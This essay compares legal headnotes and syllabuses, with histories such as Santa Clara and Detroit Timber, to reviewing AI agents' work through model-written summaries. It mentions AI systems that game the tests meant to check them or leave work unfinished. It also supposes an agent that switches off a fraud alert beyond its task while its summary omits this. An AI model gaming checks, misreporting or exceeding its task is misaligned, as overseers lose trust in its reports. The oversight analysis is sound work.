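# What legal headnotes and digests show about overseeing AI through summaries

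## Headnotes, digests and AI oversight through summaries

A headnote is a short statement of a point of law that an editor places before the text of a court's decision. Lawyers in common-law countries rely on headnotes because their courts follow earlier decisions, and there are far more decisions than anyone can read. People who supervise AI systems have begun to work in a similar way. An AI system spends hours on a task, a model condenses the record of that work into a page, and a person reads the page before approving the work. Lawyers have had more than two centuries to learn how relying on summaries goes wrong and what keeps it reasonably reliable, though their experience applies to AI only to the extent that the two settings are alike.

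Headnotes developed alongside binding precedent. Once judges treated earlier rulings as binding, lawyers had to know quickly what each case had decided. Paul Magrath, writing in *Counsel* magazine, traces the headnote's modern form to Sir James Burrow, who reported cases in the Court of King's Bench in the eighteenth century. Private reporters met lawyers' needs so poorly that the profession set up the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, the official publisher of law reports for England and Wales, which has printed headnotes since 1865.

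### One decision and its summaries

Suppose an American state's court of appeals hears a dispute over a box of vaccines that a courier left on a hot porch. The court rules that a carrier must pay for goods spoiled by heat if a business customer had told it in writing to keep them cold. The judge writes a thirty-page opinion explaining why. This opinion is the primary source that everyone will later summarise, and the judges and the parties' lawyers read all of it. The court releases it as a stand-alone document, and commercial publishers then add their own material. The University of Illinois' *Law 627*, a course guide to legal research, tells students to keep that material separate from the opinion, because only the judge's words can serve as precedent.

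Some courts also publish a syllabus, a summary of the whole decision. At the US Supreme Court, an official called the Reporter of Decisions writes it. Wagner, who once held that post, described in *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (2013) how he took a digital copy of the main opinion and cut it down to the essentials. The chambers of the Justice who wrote the opinion then approved the result. In a talk printed in the proceedings of the *Second International Symposium on Official Law Reporting* (2004), Wagner said the longest syllabus of his tenure reduced 297 pages to 19, in a 2003 case on campaign finance.

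The vaccine case gets no syllabus, but a publisher's editor reads the opinion and writes a headnote for each point of law. One might read: "A carrier that a business customer has told in writing to keep goods cold is liable if heat spoils them." The editor also gives the headnote a subject number, which places it in a digest, a collection of headnotes from many cases arranged by subject. On Westlaw, one of the two big American legal databases, a reader can click from a headnote to others with the same number, or to later cases that cite the decision on that point, as Stanford's Robert Crown Law Library explains. Someone browsing the digest sees the vaccine case as one sentence among hundreds about carriers.

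Three years later, a lawyer has a client whose orchids overheated in a van. She reads several dozen headnotes under the same subject number and opens six opinions, including the vaccine case. She also looks up the vaccine case in a citator, a service that lists the later cases citing a decision and labels whether they weakened or overruled it. If the label is red, the Illinois guide tells students to read the citing case, since the later court may have rejected some other part of the decision. She then writes her brief, the written argument for the court, with one sentence on the vaccine case and a pinpoint citation to the exact page that supports it. Her opponent, the judge and the judge's clerk all read that sentence, and each can check the page or take her word for it.

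If the judge accepts the sentence and repeats it in a judgment, an editor writes a headnote for that judgment too, and the citator lists the new judgment as following the vaccine case. A bad headnote does lasting harm at this point, because any error the lawyer copied from it would now be in a judge's own words. A careful reader who opened the later judgment would find the error confirmed there, and would have to read the vaccine judgment to discover it.

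### Finding a source and replacing it

Librarians and publishers agree that readers should use headnotes to find their way to judgments, not as a substitute for them. The Stanford library recommends headnotes for finding cases but tells students never to cite them. Magrath calls the headnote a guide to the judgment, which now includes the page or paragraph numbers where the court's conclusions appear. Magrath adds that a wrong headnote is the part of a report most likely to mislead.

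A summary can work better than the source for finding cases. Edward Jessen, then California's Reporter of Decisions, gave the 2004 symposium the example of searching for a case in which a car hits a curb. A researcher could try every synonym for "car" and still miss the right opinion because the judge had written only "1947 DeSoto", while an editor's headnote would include the ordinary word.

In practice the two uses overlap. The lawyer with the orchids opened six opinions and passed over several dozen others on the strength of their headnotes alone. A misleading headnote on a case she opened would have done little damage, since she had the opinion in front of her. But if a headnote had made a helpful case look irrelevant, she would have missed the case and had no reason to suspect it. According to Ginsburg's *Workways of the United States Supreme Court* (2001), the Justices screen petitions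 in the same way, speed-reading clerks' memoranda and turning to the petition itself when in doubt.

### Readers who stop at the syllabus

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg also thought that busy judges and lawyers often had time to read only the summary of the Court's decisions. Wagner recalled that she added facts and reasoning to the syllabuses he drafted for her opinions, while Justices Stevens and Scalia usually wanted theirs shorter. Townsend (2021), in *Supreme Court Opinion Syllabus as Persuasive Authority?*, quotes her from a 2002 law journal article as saying that she rewrote passages "mindful that busy lawyers and judges may not read more".

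Wagner thought figures from Cornell University tended to support her. Cornell's Legal Information Institute publishes the Court's decisions free online, and its director, Thomas Bruce, told the symposium that roughly seven times as many people read a decision's syllabus on the site as read the majority opinion. At that ratio, at least six in seven syllabus readers did not open the opinion there, though some may have read it elsewhere.

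The figure is weaker evidence about lawyers and judges. Bruce gave it while describing members of the public who want to see what a court decided without going through the press, and he had warned that his knowledge of the audience was neither comprehensive nor systematic. Government lawyers and lawyers abroad also used the site, but he did not count them separately. The ratio does establish that most of a large and interested audience will stop at a summary when the source is a click away.

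The evidence about the legal profession itself is testimony, and it is mixed. A few attorneys asked Wagner whether they could cite the syllabus instead of the opinion, which worried him because it suggested they thought the two differed. Townsend, a tax lawyer, cited the syllabus of a 1979 case because it put his point more crisply than the opinion, but he had consulted both and knew that lawyers of his generation would disapprove. Anne Roland, then Registrar of the Supreme Court of Canada, spoke at the symposium of "those rare cases" in which a judgment is so long that a lawyer turns to the headnote. Ginsburg's view is probably the better informed about her own Court, though nobody in this exchange had collected counts.

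The Court also encourages reliance on the syllabus, up to a point. It has given journalists the syllabus with the opinions since 1970, because broadcast and wire reporters used to have only minutes to get through hundreds of pages, as the Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works* explains. But the Court notes on every syllabus that it is not part of the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion* reproduces the note, which cites *Detroit Timber*, a 1906 ruling in which the Court refused to follow a misleading syllabus.

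### The same arrangement in AI oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that people could not check in full or unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions that address different difficulties. The 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues concerns making good use of limited human attention, while the 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues concerns supervising systems that may be better than people at the task. A lawyer with a headnote has only the first difficulty, because she could understand the full opinion if she had time to read it.

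*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several proposed oversight methods: adversarial protocols, checking a model's reasoning step by step, and splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can make. The best-known adversarial protocol is debate, in which two AI advisers argue for opposite answers before a judge. Yet Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

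Instead, people seem to do something closer to reading headnotes. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, said that he and his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher described having one model read another's output, and thought that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

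Suppose a company asks an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through many steps of its own, to repair the software that handles customer refunds. The agent's full record contains the instructions, each command, each code change and each test result. A model writes a summary of this record. An engineer who reads the summary and approves the repair without opening the record is doing summary-only review.

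| Stage | Law | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Primary source | The court's opinion | The agent's full record |
| Summary | An editor's headnote or the Reporter's syllabus | A model's summary of the record |
| Reliance | A lawyer cites the case and a judge accepts the citation | A reviewer approves the work |
| What others build on it | Later judgments | Released software, research findings, further agents' tasks |
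| Later correction | Citators and later courts | Investigation after a defect appears |

The bottom row is the loosest match. A citator tracks a decision for as long as lawyers cite it. The closest equivalent in AI development may be a proposal by Chan and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues discuss, for organisations to trace defects back to the human and automated review each piece of work received. Tracing defects this way would catch an error only after it had caused trouble.

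Approval can also make matters worse when reviewers are unable to do the checking. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance in that case.

### Three ways a summary fails

A summary can invent something (fabrication), misstate something in the source (distortion), or leave out something that matters even though everything it says is true (omission). The vaccine case and the refund repair give an example of each.

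| Failure | In the headnote | In the summary of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The editor adds a rule that customers must give a day's notice. The opinion contains no such rule. | The summary lists a test under heavy traffic. The agent never ran one. |
| Distortion | The editor writes that a carrier is liable if it "should have known" the goods needed cooling. The court required written notice. | The summary gives all tests as passed. Two failed. |
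| Omission | The editor leaves out that the rule covers business customers only. | The summary describes the repair correctly and leaves out that the agent also switched off a fraud alert. |

These failures differ in how much a reader must do to catch them. A pinpoint citation is often enough to catch the first two, since a reader who turns to the page will see that the notice rule is not there or that the court's test was narrower. It doesn't help with the fraud alert, because no reference in the summary leads to it. To find the alert, the engineer would have to read the record or search it for a kind of problem she had already thought of.

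A summary is also meant to leave things out. Wagner thought that a syllabus must be accurate but need not be comprehensive, since one that reflected every point would be almost as long as the opinion. Whether an omission is a fault therefore depends on what the reader needed to know, which the summariser has to guess in advance.

### Where the two settings differ

Legal publishers summarise many court decisions, but people can still read the originals. In 2003 the main series of reports for the federal courts of appeals ran to 37 volumes of about 150 cases each, or some 5,500 decisions, according to figures given at the 2004 symposium. The Supreme Court issued 75 to 100 opinions a term, and three lawyers wrote the syllabuses. In England the Council chose about 350 cases a year for its weekly series. AI developers produce far more work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes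 at least three quarters of their new code, and Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, has described a coming stage in which hundreds or thousands of agents run while people look only at exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

Speed makes checking harder even when there is little to check. Canada's Federal Court reports usually appeared five or six months after judgment, which left time for editing. The US Supreme Court decided *Bush v. Gore*, the case that settled the 2000 presidential election, one day after hearing argument. Wagner's office normally had the same lawyer and the same paralegal read every draft of every opinion, but that day it had to divide each opinion among several people. Wagner believed the office found most of the errors, but it could not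 make the text fully consistent until a later printing. An AI agent can work at that pace all the time. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how such systems fail, human supervision scales badly in two cases, when an agent acts faster than a person can review and when the work is outside the reviewer's expertise.

Legal and AI summaries also differ in who might gain from an error. A headnote editor seldom has any reason to care whether couriers or their customers win, and a publisher depends on its reputation for accuracy. The lawyer does have a stake, but she comes in after the headnote is written and faces an opponent with every reason to check her. An AI agent that summarises its own work may have a stake in what the summary says. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which AI systems left work incomplete or gamed the tests meant to check it. If training rewards work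 that looks finished, it could also reward summaries that make the work look finished. A separate model might have less of a stake, though that needs evidence. An honest summariser can still make mistakes, so removing the motive to mislead would remove only part of the risk.

Finally, a court's opinion is public and written in prose that other lawyers can follow. Law professors twice wrote to Wagner to complain that a syllabus had misread its case, which they could do because they could read both texts without anyone's permission. He stood by the syllabus each time, and the Justice reapproved it. An agent's record usually sits inside the company that ran it, and laboratories use their newest models internally before the public has access to them. The record may also be too long to read, or need expertise that the reviewer lacks. In that case, only the company's own staff are in a position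 to notice a bad summary, and they were reading it to save time.

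## Case histories of wrong headnotes and the courts that relied on them

J.C. Bancroft Davis, a former diplomat and railway president, wrote the two best-known wrong headnotes in American law. He was the US Supreme Court's Reporter of Decisions when the Court decided *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* in 1886 and *Hawley v. Diller* in 1900. The Court disowned his *Hawley* headnote less than six years after the decision, but justices were still citing his *Santa Clara* headnote in 1978.

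### The timber headnote

In *Hawley v. Diller* (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted an 1878 law on the sale of government timber land in the West. A buyer had to swear that he wanted the land for himself and had not agreed to pass it to anyone else. If he lied, he lost both the land and his money. Anyone who had bought the land from him lost it too, unless they were a bona fide purchaser, meaning someone who had bought honestly and without notice of the fraud. The buyer paid and got a receipt, then waited, sometimes for years, for the government to issue a land patent, the document that transfers legal title.

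Henry Hackley paid for a plot in Washington Territory in April 1883 and sold it the same day. The land changed hands again in 1887, and nobody accused the new buyers of fraud. The government then concluded that Hackley had been fronting for speculators. It had not yet issued a patent, so it cancelled his purchase and sold the plot to Diller, who received a patent in 1895. The 1887 buyers sued Diller, arguing that they were bona fide purchasers, and lost. Justice John Marshall Harlan adopted a rule from an earlier case that the government keeps the legal title until it issues a patent, so anyone who buys before then acquires only an equity, a weaker claim no better than the seller's.

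Davis summarized this in one sentence, writing that someone who bought from a man in Hackley's position "cannot be regarded as a bona fide purchaser" unless he bought after the government had issued a patent.

In 1902 the government sued to recover 44 tracts of timber land in Arkansas. The Martin-Alexander Lumber Company had given its employees the money to buy them, on the understanding that it would get the timber. In January 1901 the Detroit Timber and Lumber Company, which knew nothing of this arrangement, bought Martin-Alexander's whole business for $60,000 and took on its debts. Here the government had not cancelled the employees' purchases. It had issued patents for 13 of the tracts before the Detroit company bought the business, and it issued the other 31 by May 1901. The government's lawyers argued that the company had bought the timber too early to count as a bona fide purchaser.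 They said *Hawley* had settled the question, and they relied on Davis's sentence as proof.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906). Justice David Brewer wrote that a headnote is "simply the work of the reporter", giving the reporter's own understanding of a case for the convenience of lawyers, though he acknowledged that some states had a different rule by statute. He called this headnote "a misinterpretation of the scope of the decision", pointing out that the government had never issued a patent on Hackley's fraudulent purchase, only on Diller's later one. Brewer held that a patent, once issued, takes effect from the date of the original purchase, and that courts can use this rule to protect an honest buyer. The company kept the 27 tracts it had bought from the employees and owed the government nothing for the timber it had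 cut.

The first half of Davis's sentence in the headnote has support in Harlan's opinion. Harlan quoted an earlier judge who had ruled against a group of innocent buyers partly because they "all purchased before the issue of the patent", and he approved that judge's rule. Brewer summarised *Hawley* in almost the same words as that first half, three pages before he criticised the headnote. But the second half turned Harlan's reasoning into a general rule about timing. That rule covered buyers like the Detroit company, whose sellers did eventually receive patents, although Harlan's case involved no such buyer.

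So the headnote, if it was wrong, misstated how far the decision reached. The Court may instead have narrowed its own earlier ruling and found it convenient to blame the Reporter. Harlan dissented in *Detroit Timber* but gave no reasons, so his dissent doesn't show whether he thought Davis had understood him. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that Davis had retired in 1902, which may have made him easier to criticise.

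This kind of error is hard to catch even for a reader who opens the source. A government lawyer who checked the headnote against Harlan's opinion would have found plenty of support for it. To see the problem, he would have had to compare the facts of *Hawley* with those of his own case and notice that the patents made a difference. The engineer reviewing the refund repair could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent tests refunds only to credit cards and the summary lists refunds as working. She opens the record, finds a test that passed, and approves a repair that fails for customers who paid by bank transfer.

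The next Reporter put Brewer's point about headnotes into the syllabus of *Detroit Timber*. Wagner has no doubt that the ruling led the Court to insist on strict accuracy and to have Justices' chambers review each syllabus. Justice Ginsburg called *Detroit Timber* the Court's most frequently cited case, because every new syllabus now cites it.

### Corporations as persons

*Santa Clara* began as a tax dispute. California did not let railroads deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property, as other owners could. The Southern Pacific argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. For the argument to work, "person" had to include corporations. Harkins's *The Uneasy Relationship of Hobby Lobby, Conestoga Wood, the Affordable Care Act* (2014) uses the briefs, the Court's minutes and private letters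 to reconstruct what happened next.

Just before the argument opened on January 26, 1886, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told the lawyers that the Court did not wish to hear them on that question. He apparently added that all the Justices thought the amendment did apply to these corporations. But the Court did not decide the question when it ruled on May 10. Harlan, who wrote this opinion too, found that the railroad's tax bill had included its fences, which state law did not allow. He wrote that this made the whole tax invalid, so the Court had no need to consider the constitutional questions. Justice Stephen Field, who had ruled for the railroad in the lower court, complained in a companion case that his colleagues should have decided them.

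On May 26 Davis wrote to Waite, setting out the remark as he remembered it and asking whether he had caught the Chief Justice's words correctly. Waite replied five days later that the note was accurate enough. He let Davis decide whether the report needed to mention the remark, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decisions".

Davis used the remark twice. In his introduction to the case, he printed it as a direct quotation from Waite. Davis's note, which Waite had approved, referred to the Fourteenth Amendment in general, but the printed quotation named the equal protection clause. He also turned the remark into the first headnote: "The defendant Corporations are persons within the intent of" that clause. Davis acknowledged in the introduction that the Court had not decided the constitutional question, so a reader who went on past the headnote had some warning.

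Wagner says that generations of commentators have believed Davis made the rule up. Harkins comes close to that view. He writes that Davis misstated the decision "knowingly, and falsely", and suggests that Davis, a former railway president, may have sympathised with the railroad. Wagner, who held Davis's office a century later, replies that Davis had the Chief Justice's authority and that the Court ratified the headnote in later decisions. Wagner thinks Davis made a different mistake by forgetting that a syllabus must summarise the decision and not go beyond it.

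The letters support Wagner on Davis's honesty. A man who planned to deceive the profession would hardly have written to the Chief Justice first, and Harkins himself records that the two were close friends and that Waite had lived in Davis's house during his first year on the Court. But Wagner's defence of the introduction does not extend to the headnote, because Waite gave Davis permission only to report a remark, not to present it as a holding. The sentence in which Waite gave that permission also reminded Davis that the Court had avoided the question.

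Davis's headnote reported a ruling that the decision did not contain, although he based it on a real event. A model summarising an agent's work could easily do the same. If the engineer had mentioned in her instructions that the fraud checks were surely fine, the summary might list them as confirmed when the agent had never looked at them.

### How the headnote became an authority

Harkins traced how judges later treated the case:

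| Case | Judge | Treatment of *Santa Clara* |
|---|---|---|
| *Fire Association v. New York* (1886) | Harlan, dissenting | Relied on Waite's remark as showing that corporations are persons |
| *Stockton v. Baltimore & New York Railroad* (1887) | Bradley, in a lower court | Wrote that the Court had "expressly held" that corporations have equal protection |
| *California Railroad Tax Cases* (1888) | Bradley, for the Court | Treated the question as undecided |
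| *Missouri Pacific v. Mackey* (1888) | Field, for the Court | Cited the first page, where the headnote appears |
| *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889) | Field, for the Court | Wrote that the Court had "so held", and cited the page with Waite's remark |
| *Charlotte, Columbia & Augusta Railroad v. Gibbes* (1892) | Field, for the Court | Cited *Santa Clara* and two of his own opinions |
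| *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) | Powell, for the Court | Called the point settled for almost a century, and cited the headnote |

The judges in the first five rows had all taken part in *Santa Clara*, so ignorance of the case can't explain what they wrote. Harlan relied on the remark within a year of writing an opinion that avoided the question. Justice Joseph Bradley took both positions in turn. Davis also contradicted himself when, in his notes to the 1888 tax cases, he described the constitutional questions in *Santa Clara* as "argued (and not decided)". The most likely explanation is that the Justices did think corporations were persons, as Waite had said, and that some of them were careless about the difference between what they believed and what they had decided.

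Field is harder to excuse. In 1886 he complained in print that the Court had failed to decide the question, yet in 1889 he wrote in *Beckwith* that it had decided it. He cited page 396, but the Court's opinion starts on page 397. Anyone who looked up the citation would have found Davis's account of a remark from the bench and some of the lawyers' arguments.

Few people seem to have had a reason to look. Between 1888 and 1892 Field wrote seven opinions for the Court that described corporations as persons, and the corporation lost in all seven. In *Mackey*, a railroad objected to a Kansas law that made it liable when one employee's negligence injured another. Field ruled that the law was valid because it treated all railroads alike, and added in passing that corporations were "persons within the meaning of the amendment". The winning side had no reason to dispute a sentence that hadn't harmed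 it, and the losing side agreed with it. An adversary is usually a good check on a lawyer's citations, but is of little use when neither party's result depends on the point.

Harkins infers from the pattern of the opinions that Field did this on purpose, to establish a rule that would have attracted attention if a railroad had won by it. But Field may simply have thought that Waite's remark was good enough. By 1892 Field could list three Supreme Court decisions for the proposition, and a lawyer could not have known from the list that none of them contained a reasoned ruling on the point. In *Bellotti*, a 1978 case on corporate political speech, Justice Powell cited the headnote in the majority opinion, and Justice Rehnquist cited Davis's introduction in his dissent.

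How much harm the headnote did is debatable. Waite's biographer, C. Peter Magrath (not the English law reporter Paul Magrath), thought that the remark would have been lost to history if Davis had left it out. But he also thought that Waite took corporate personality for granted, as English and American lawyers had long done. Harkins criticizes Davis and Field but concedes that almost any lawyer of the period would have read "person" to include a corporation. The Court would probably have reached the same rule without Davis's headnote.

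If the Court had reached the rule in the ordinary way, though, a Justice would have had to explain it. Harkins mainly complains that nobody did, so later courts had no reasoning to use in deciding which rights a corporation shares with a human being. His example is two federal appeals courts that considered, on virtually identical facts, whether a company could claim religious objections to providing contraceptive insurance. They reached opposite answers, and their eleven judges wrote eight separate opinions. The headnote isn't to blame for all of this, since the Court had more than a century to supply the missing reasons, but Field's citations let the Court treat the question as closed.

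Nobody has corrected the headnote. In 2004 an angry reader wrote to Wagner demanding a correction, and Wagner replied that he could do nothing. The Court invites readers to report typographical and other formal errors before it prints the final version of a decision, but it has no procedure for correcting the substance of an old syllabus. Wagner thought none was needed, because the Court now tells readers that the syllabus is not part of the opinion. That answer is weak in this case, because two Justices cited Davis's material in 1978, more than seventy years after *Detroit Timber*.

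Commercial publishers offered a partial correction, perhaps unintentionally. West's edition of *Santa Clara* has no such headnote, though it keeps Davis's introduction and the remark. The *Lawyers' Edition* has a similar headnote, but puts it last of four. Lawyers who used different editions therefore got different impressions of what the case was about, and a lawyer who compared two of them would at least have seen that something was odd.

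### English reports with no original behind them

Field's readers could have found the opinion by turning one page, but English lawyers before the nineteenth century often had no written opinion to consult. Judges usually gave their reasons aloud, and private reporters took notes and published them under their own names. If a reporter misheard, his mistaken account could be the only one that survived.

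Magrath describes how uneven these reports were. Lawyers said that Espinasse, whose six volumes cover 1793 to 1807, was deaf and "heard one half of a case and reported the other". Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, forbade anyone to cite Barnardiston's reports of Chancery cases from 1726 to 1735, because they would only mislead students. A reporter named Dickens published two volumes of cases from 1559 to 1792, most of which he can't have heard himself.

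Cases that more than one reporter covered are better evidence than the joke about Espinasse, which is only gossip, or Mansfield's ban, which is one well-informed judge's opinion. Some of these cases appear in different series with different holdings, so a lawyer who had not been in court could tell that at least one reporter was wrong, but not which one. When a case had only one reporter, he had no warning. A company can make the same comparison by having two models summarise an agent's work separately, though a disagreement would not show which summary was wrong.

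By the middle of the nineteenth century there were sixteen authorised series of law reports, but in 1853 the Society for Promoting the Amendment of the Law complained that the lack of a comprehensive and reliable set caused "glorious uncertainty". It argued that if the state had a duty to publish its statutes, it should take as much care over the law that judges declared. Ten years later the barrister W.T.S. Daniel wrote to the Solicitor-General that the reports were expensive, slow to appear and incomplete. He enclosed a paper by Nathaniel Lindley, later a senior judge, on which cases reporters should publish or leave out. The Incorporated Council still selects its cases by Lindley's criteria.

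In the early seventeenth century, the judge and law reporter Sir Edward Coke advised readers to use abridgments, the digests of the time, as tables for finding the full reports, and to trust only the full reports. Stanford Law School gives its students much the same advice about headnotes. This rule protects a reader against a bad abridgment of a good report, but it would not have helped someone who followed a reference to an unreliable report, such as one of Barnardiston's. An engineer who goes from a summary to the agent's record has a similar problem if the record is incomplete.

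### Warnings to modern lawyers

Lawyers may still make the government's mistake in *Detroit Timber*. Tillman (2023), in *Practice Tip*, warns readers not to cite text near the start of an old American case without checking who wrote it. A judge's mistake is part of the law until someone overturns it, he explains, but a lawyer who relies on an editor's mistake is to blame for it.

A lawyer in a hurry can also mistake an argument for a ruling, because early reporters often printed the lawyers' arguments before the decision. The mistake is even easier to make when the argument came from a retired judge whom the editor called "Judge" out of politeness. Tillman warns that a suspicious court may take an innocent slip for an attempt to mislead it. He adds that such errors pass from one generation to the next and sometimes replace the truth, as happened with *Santa Clara*.

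Three readers replied to Tillman with their own experiences. Tom Veal, who mostly practices federal employee benefits law, was astounded by how many citations, including those by judges, led to cases that did not support the point or even contradicted it. Another reader described a case in which the lawyers on both sides and the judge had all relied on a dissent, because the old report printed it before the majority opinion. The judge refused to reconsider. The third, a scientist in biology and medicine, often looked up a cited article and found that it did not support the claim. These are anecdotes from a blog's comment section, and none of the three readers named a case or an article that others could check. Veal was also describing bad citations in general, which can come from misreading an opinion or copying from another brief as easily as from relying on a headnote. Recent scandals over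 cases invented by AI systems involve a different problem, because a lawyer who looks up one of those cases finds nothing.

### Errors that nobody looked for

People found the errors in these histories because they had a strong reason to look. The Detroit company stood to lose its land and a good deal of money. Corporate personhood became one of the most disputed ideas in American law, so historians searched Waite's papers and found the letters. A wrong headnote on a dull point in a case nobody fought over would have left no such record, and neither would a headnote that led lawyers to overlook a useful case.

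The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to which errors are common. Both of the headnotes that made Davis notorious overstated what the court had decided, the kind of error an opponent can attack in court. But a 1908 review of his work in the journal *Law Notes*, published after his death and quoted by Harkins as further evidence against him, complained that many of his headnotes "entirely fail to show what the court decided". If the journal was right, Davis may have left out what the court decided more often than he overstated it.

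Case histories can show how a wrong summary arises and how it spreads from one judgment to the next, but not how often summaries are wrong. *Santa Clara* appears in volume 118 of the Court's official reports and *Hawley* in volume 178. Two bad headnotes in some sixty volumes would be an excellent record, but finding out whether Davis's record was that good would require comparing a random sample of his headnotes with the opinions.

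## How courts and publishers check a headnote before it is printed

Davis asked Chief Justice Waite to confirm his note about *Santa Clara*, seemingly by choice. At the US Supreme Court, Justices' chambers now routinely review headnotes. In England, the judge approves a proof that several editors have already read. In Ohio and Brazil, the court writes its own summary, while in Italy a separate office writes it independently of the judges who decided the case.

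Most of the evidence about these procedures comes from rules, manuals and articles by the people who run them. These documents explain what staff should do, but not how often they do it or how many bad headnotes still reach print. Practice can differ widely from the rules. In *The Supreme Court Rules for the Reporting of Opinions* (1985), Richman and Reynolds examined an Ohio statute on publishing court decisions and found that officials and judges had often disregarded at least two of its key provisions. For example, the statute seemed to require the state's Reporter to publish every opinion that the appeals courts sent him, but he published only a small share.

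### Approval by the judge

At the US Supreme Court, the chambers of the Justice who wrote the opinion approves the Reporter's draft. This should catch most misreadings. If an editor wrote that a carrier is liable when it "should have known" that the vaccines needed cooling, the judge who had required written notice would probably see the mistake at once.

Wagner describes a handful of complaints that he took back to chambers, which reapproved the syllabus each time. This is mildly reassuring, but the examples are few, and the chambers judging each complaint had already approved the syllabus once.

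An author's approval is less likely to catch a headnote that errs in the direction the author prefers. A majority opinion normally needs five votes, and a Justice may join only because the author has agreed to keep the rule narrow. Wagner mentions approval only by the author's chambers, so an author who had wanted a broader rule could approve a headnote stating that rule without consulting the colleagues who had objected to it. He gives no example, but *Santa Clara* suggests how this might happen. Davis consulted Waite and not Harlan, the opinion's author, but Harlan might well have approved the headnote too, since he relied on Waite's remark later that year.

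In AI oversight, the nearest equivalent would be to ask the agent that repaired the refund software whether the summary of its work is correct. The agent is well placed to spot a misdescribed test. But if it has learned to make its work look finished, it is a poor judge of whether the summary should mention the fraud alert.

In England, editors do much more of the work before the judge sees anything. At the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR), at least three people proofread each report in the main series. According to ICLR's *The burden of proofs*, these are the reporter who covered the case, a desk editor, and a sub-editor or series editor. They check every case reference and compare every quotation word for word with its original. They look up official papers at their source and textbooks by edition and page. If Parliament has amended a statute, they identify the amendment so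 that readers know which version the judge relied on.

ICLR then sends a proof to the judge or judges for approval. If the editors doubt a citation or quotation in the judgment, they attach a note. Sometimes the court then corrects its official transcript as well and circulates the new version to other publishers.

Nearly every item on ICLR's list has a definite answer, such as whether a quotation matches its source. ICLR lists no test for whether a headnote states a rule too broadly, which is a matter of judgment for the editors and the judge. It also does not describe how closely judges read the headnote on their proofs. ICLR promises subscribers reports as accurate "as is humanly possible", but does not say how many errors each person who checks them finds.

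Barristers also take part in the check. The most important cases appear in a series called *The Law Reports*, often with a summary of each side's arguments, and ICLR sends these cases for approval to the barristers, who in effect wrote that summary. ICLR does not say whether the barristers also see the headnote. If they do, the losing side has a chance to object to it before publication, which would be a stronger check than another proofreader.

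The procedure is different for the UK Supreme Court because ICLR wants to publish its judgments as soon as possible. ICLR's reporters proofread the judgment before the court delivers it, and the judges do not see the text again before it appears in the *Weekly Law Reports* or a specialist series. The judges receive new proofs later if the case is going into *The Law Reports*. Lawyers may therefore rely for a time on reports from the country's highest court that its judges have not approved in their final form.

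### Summaries that the court writes itself

Under the Ohio Revised Code (2021), the judge who delivers an opinion prepares its syllabus, and a majority of the court approves it. Majority approval guards against a judge who would prefer a broader rule than the opinion supports, because the judges who joined the narrow opinion also have a say in how the syllabus summarises it. It is less useful against a mistake that the whole majority shares.

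Ohio's judges also have more reason to be careful. Lehman and Phelps explain in *Syllabus*, a legal encyclopedia entry, that a syllabus has no legal effect in many states, but in Ohio the court's own syllabus is part of the decision and counts as a statement of the law. If an Ohio syllabus made carriers liable for what they "should have known", a lawyer could cite that sentence as law, and her opponent could not dismiss it as an editor's opinion.

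By July 2012 the court's rules gave the syllabus a smaller role. Under the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Supreme Court Rules for the Reporting of Opinions* (2012), the law is in the text of the opinion, including its footnotes and the syllabus "if one is provided". A majority opinion without a syllabus has the same authority as one with a syllabus. The court numbers the paragraphs of each opinion to help lawyers give pinpoint citations, but leaves the syllabus out of the numbering. These rules encourage lawyers to read the opinion itself. However, they give no reasons and do not explain what a lawyer should do if the syllabus and the rest of the opinion disagree.

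Brazilian courts also write their own headnotes, called *ementas*. In 2024 the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, recommended a standard form for them. The CNJ's *Manual de Padronização de Ementas* divides the *ementa* into a short heading, the facts and the request, the questions in dispute, the reasons, and the result, followed by a list of the relevant laws and cases. If the decision lays down a rule, the writer states it separately in numbered sentences.

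The manual rewrites real decisions to show how this works. One concerned paternity leave, which Brazil's constitution promises but Congress had never regulated. The *ementa* lists two questions: whether this failure was unlawful, given that a temporary provision already allowed five days, and what should follow if it was. The numbered sentences then give the answers: the omission was unlawful, Congress had eighteen months to correct it, and after that the Supreme Federal Court would set the length of the leave.

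A form like this requires the writer to list every question and give each reason its own paragraph, so a reader can easily see when a question has no answer. But a writer who overlooks a question will probably overlook its answer too, and the form does not prevent a rule from being too broad. The manual's drafting guide does not assign anyone to check the finished text. CNJ was less concerned with accuracy than with producing *ementas* that the public could understand, that courts could use to find and apply precedents, and that AI systems could process easily. The code of civil procedure does not even list the *ementa* among the essential parts of a judgment.

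Companies could borrow the idea for agents' summaries by adding a heading for changes that were not in the instructions. The switched-off fraud alert would go there, if the summariser had noticed it.

### Editors who do not answer to the judge

Italy's Court of Cassation, the highest court for ordinary civil and criminal cases, has an office called the Massimario that writes its official headnotes, or *massime*. Its staff belong to the career judiciary but work independently of the panels that decide the cases. Di Iasi (2017), in *La fata ignorante*, traces the office to three magistrates whom the government assigned to the court's president in 1924. That president, Mariano D'Amelio, wanted above all to prevent contradictions that arose "unconsciously", when one panel did not know that another had already ruled the opposite way.

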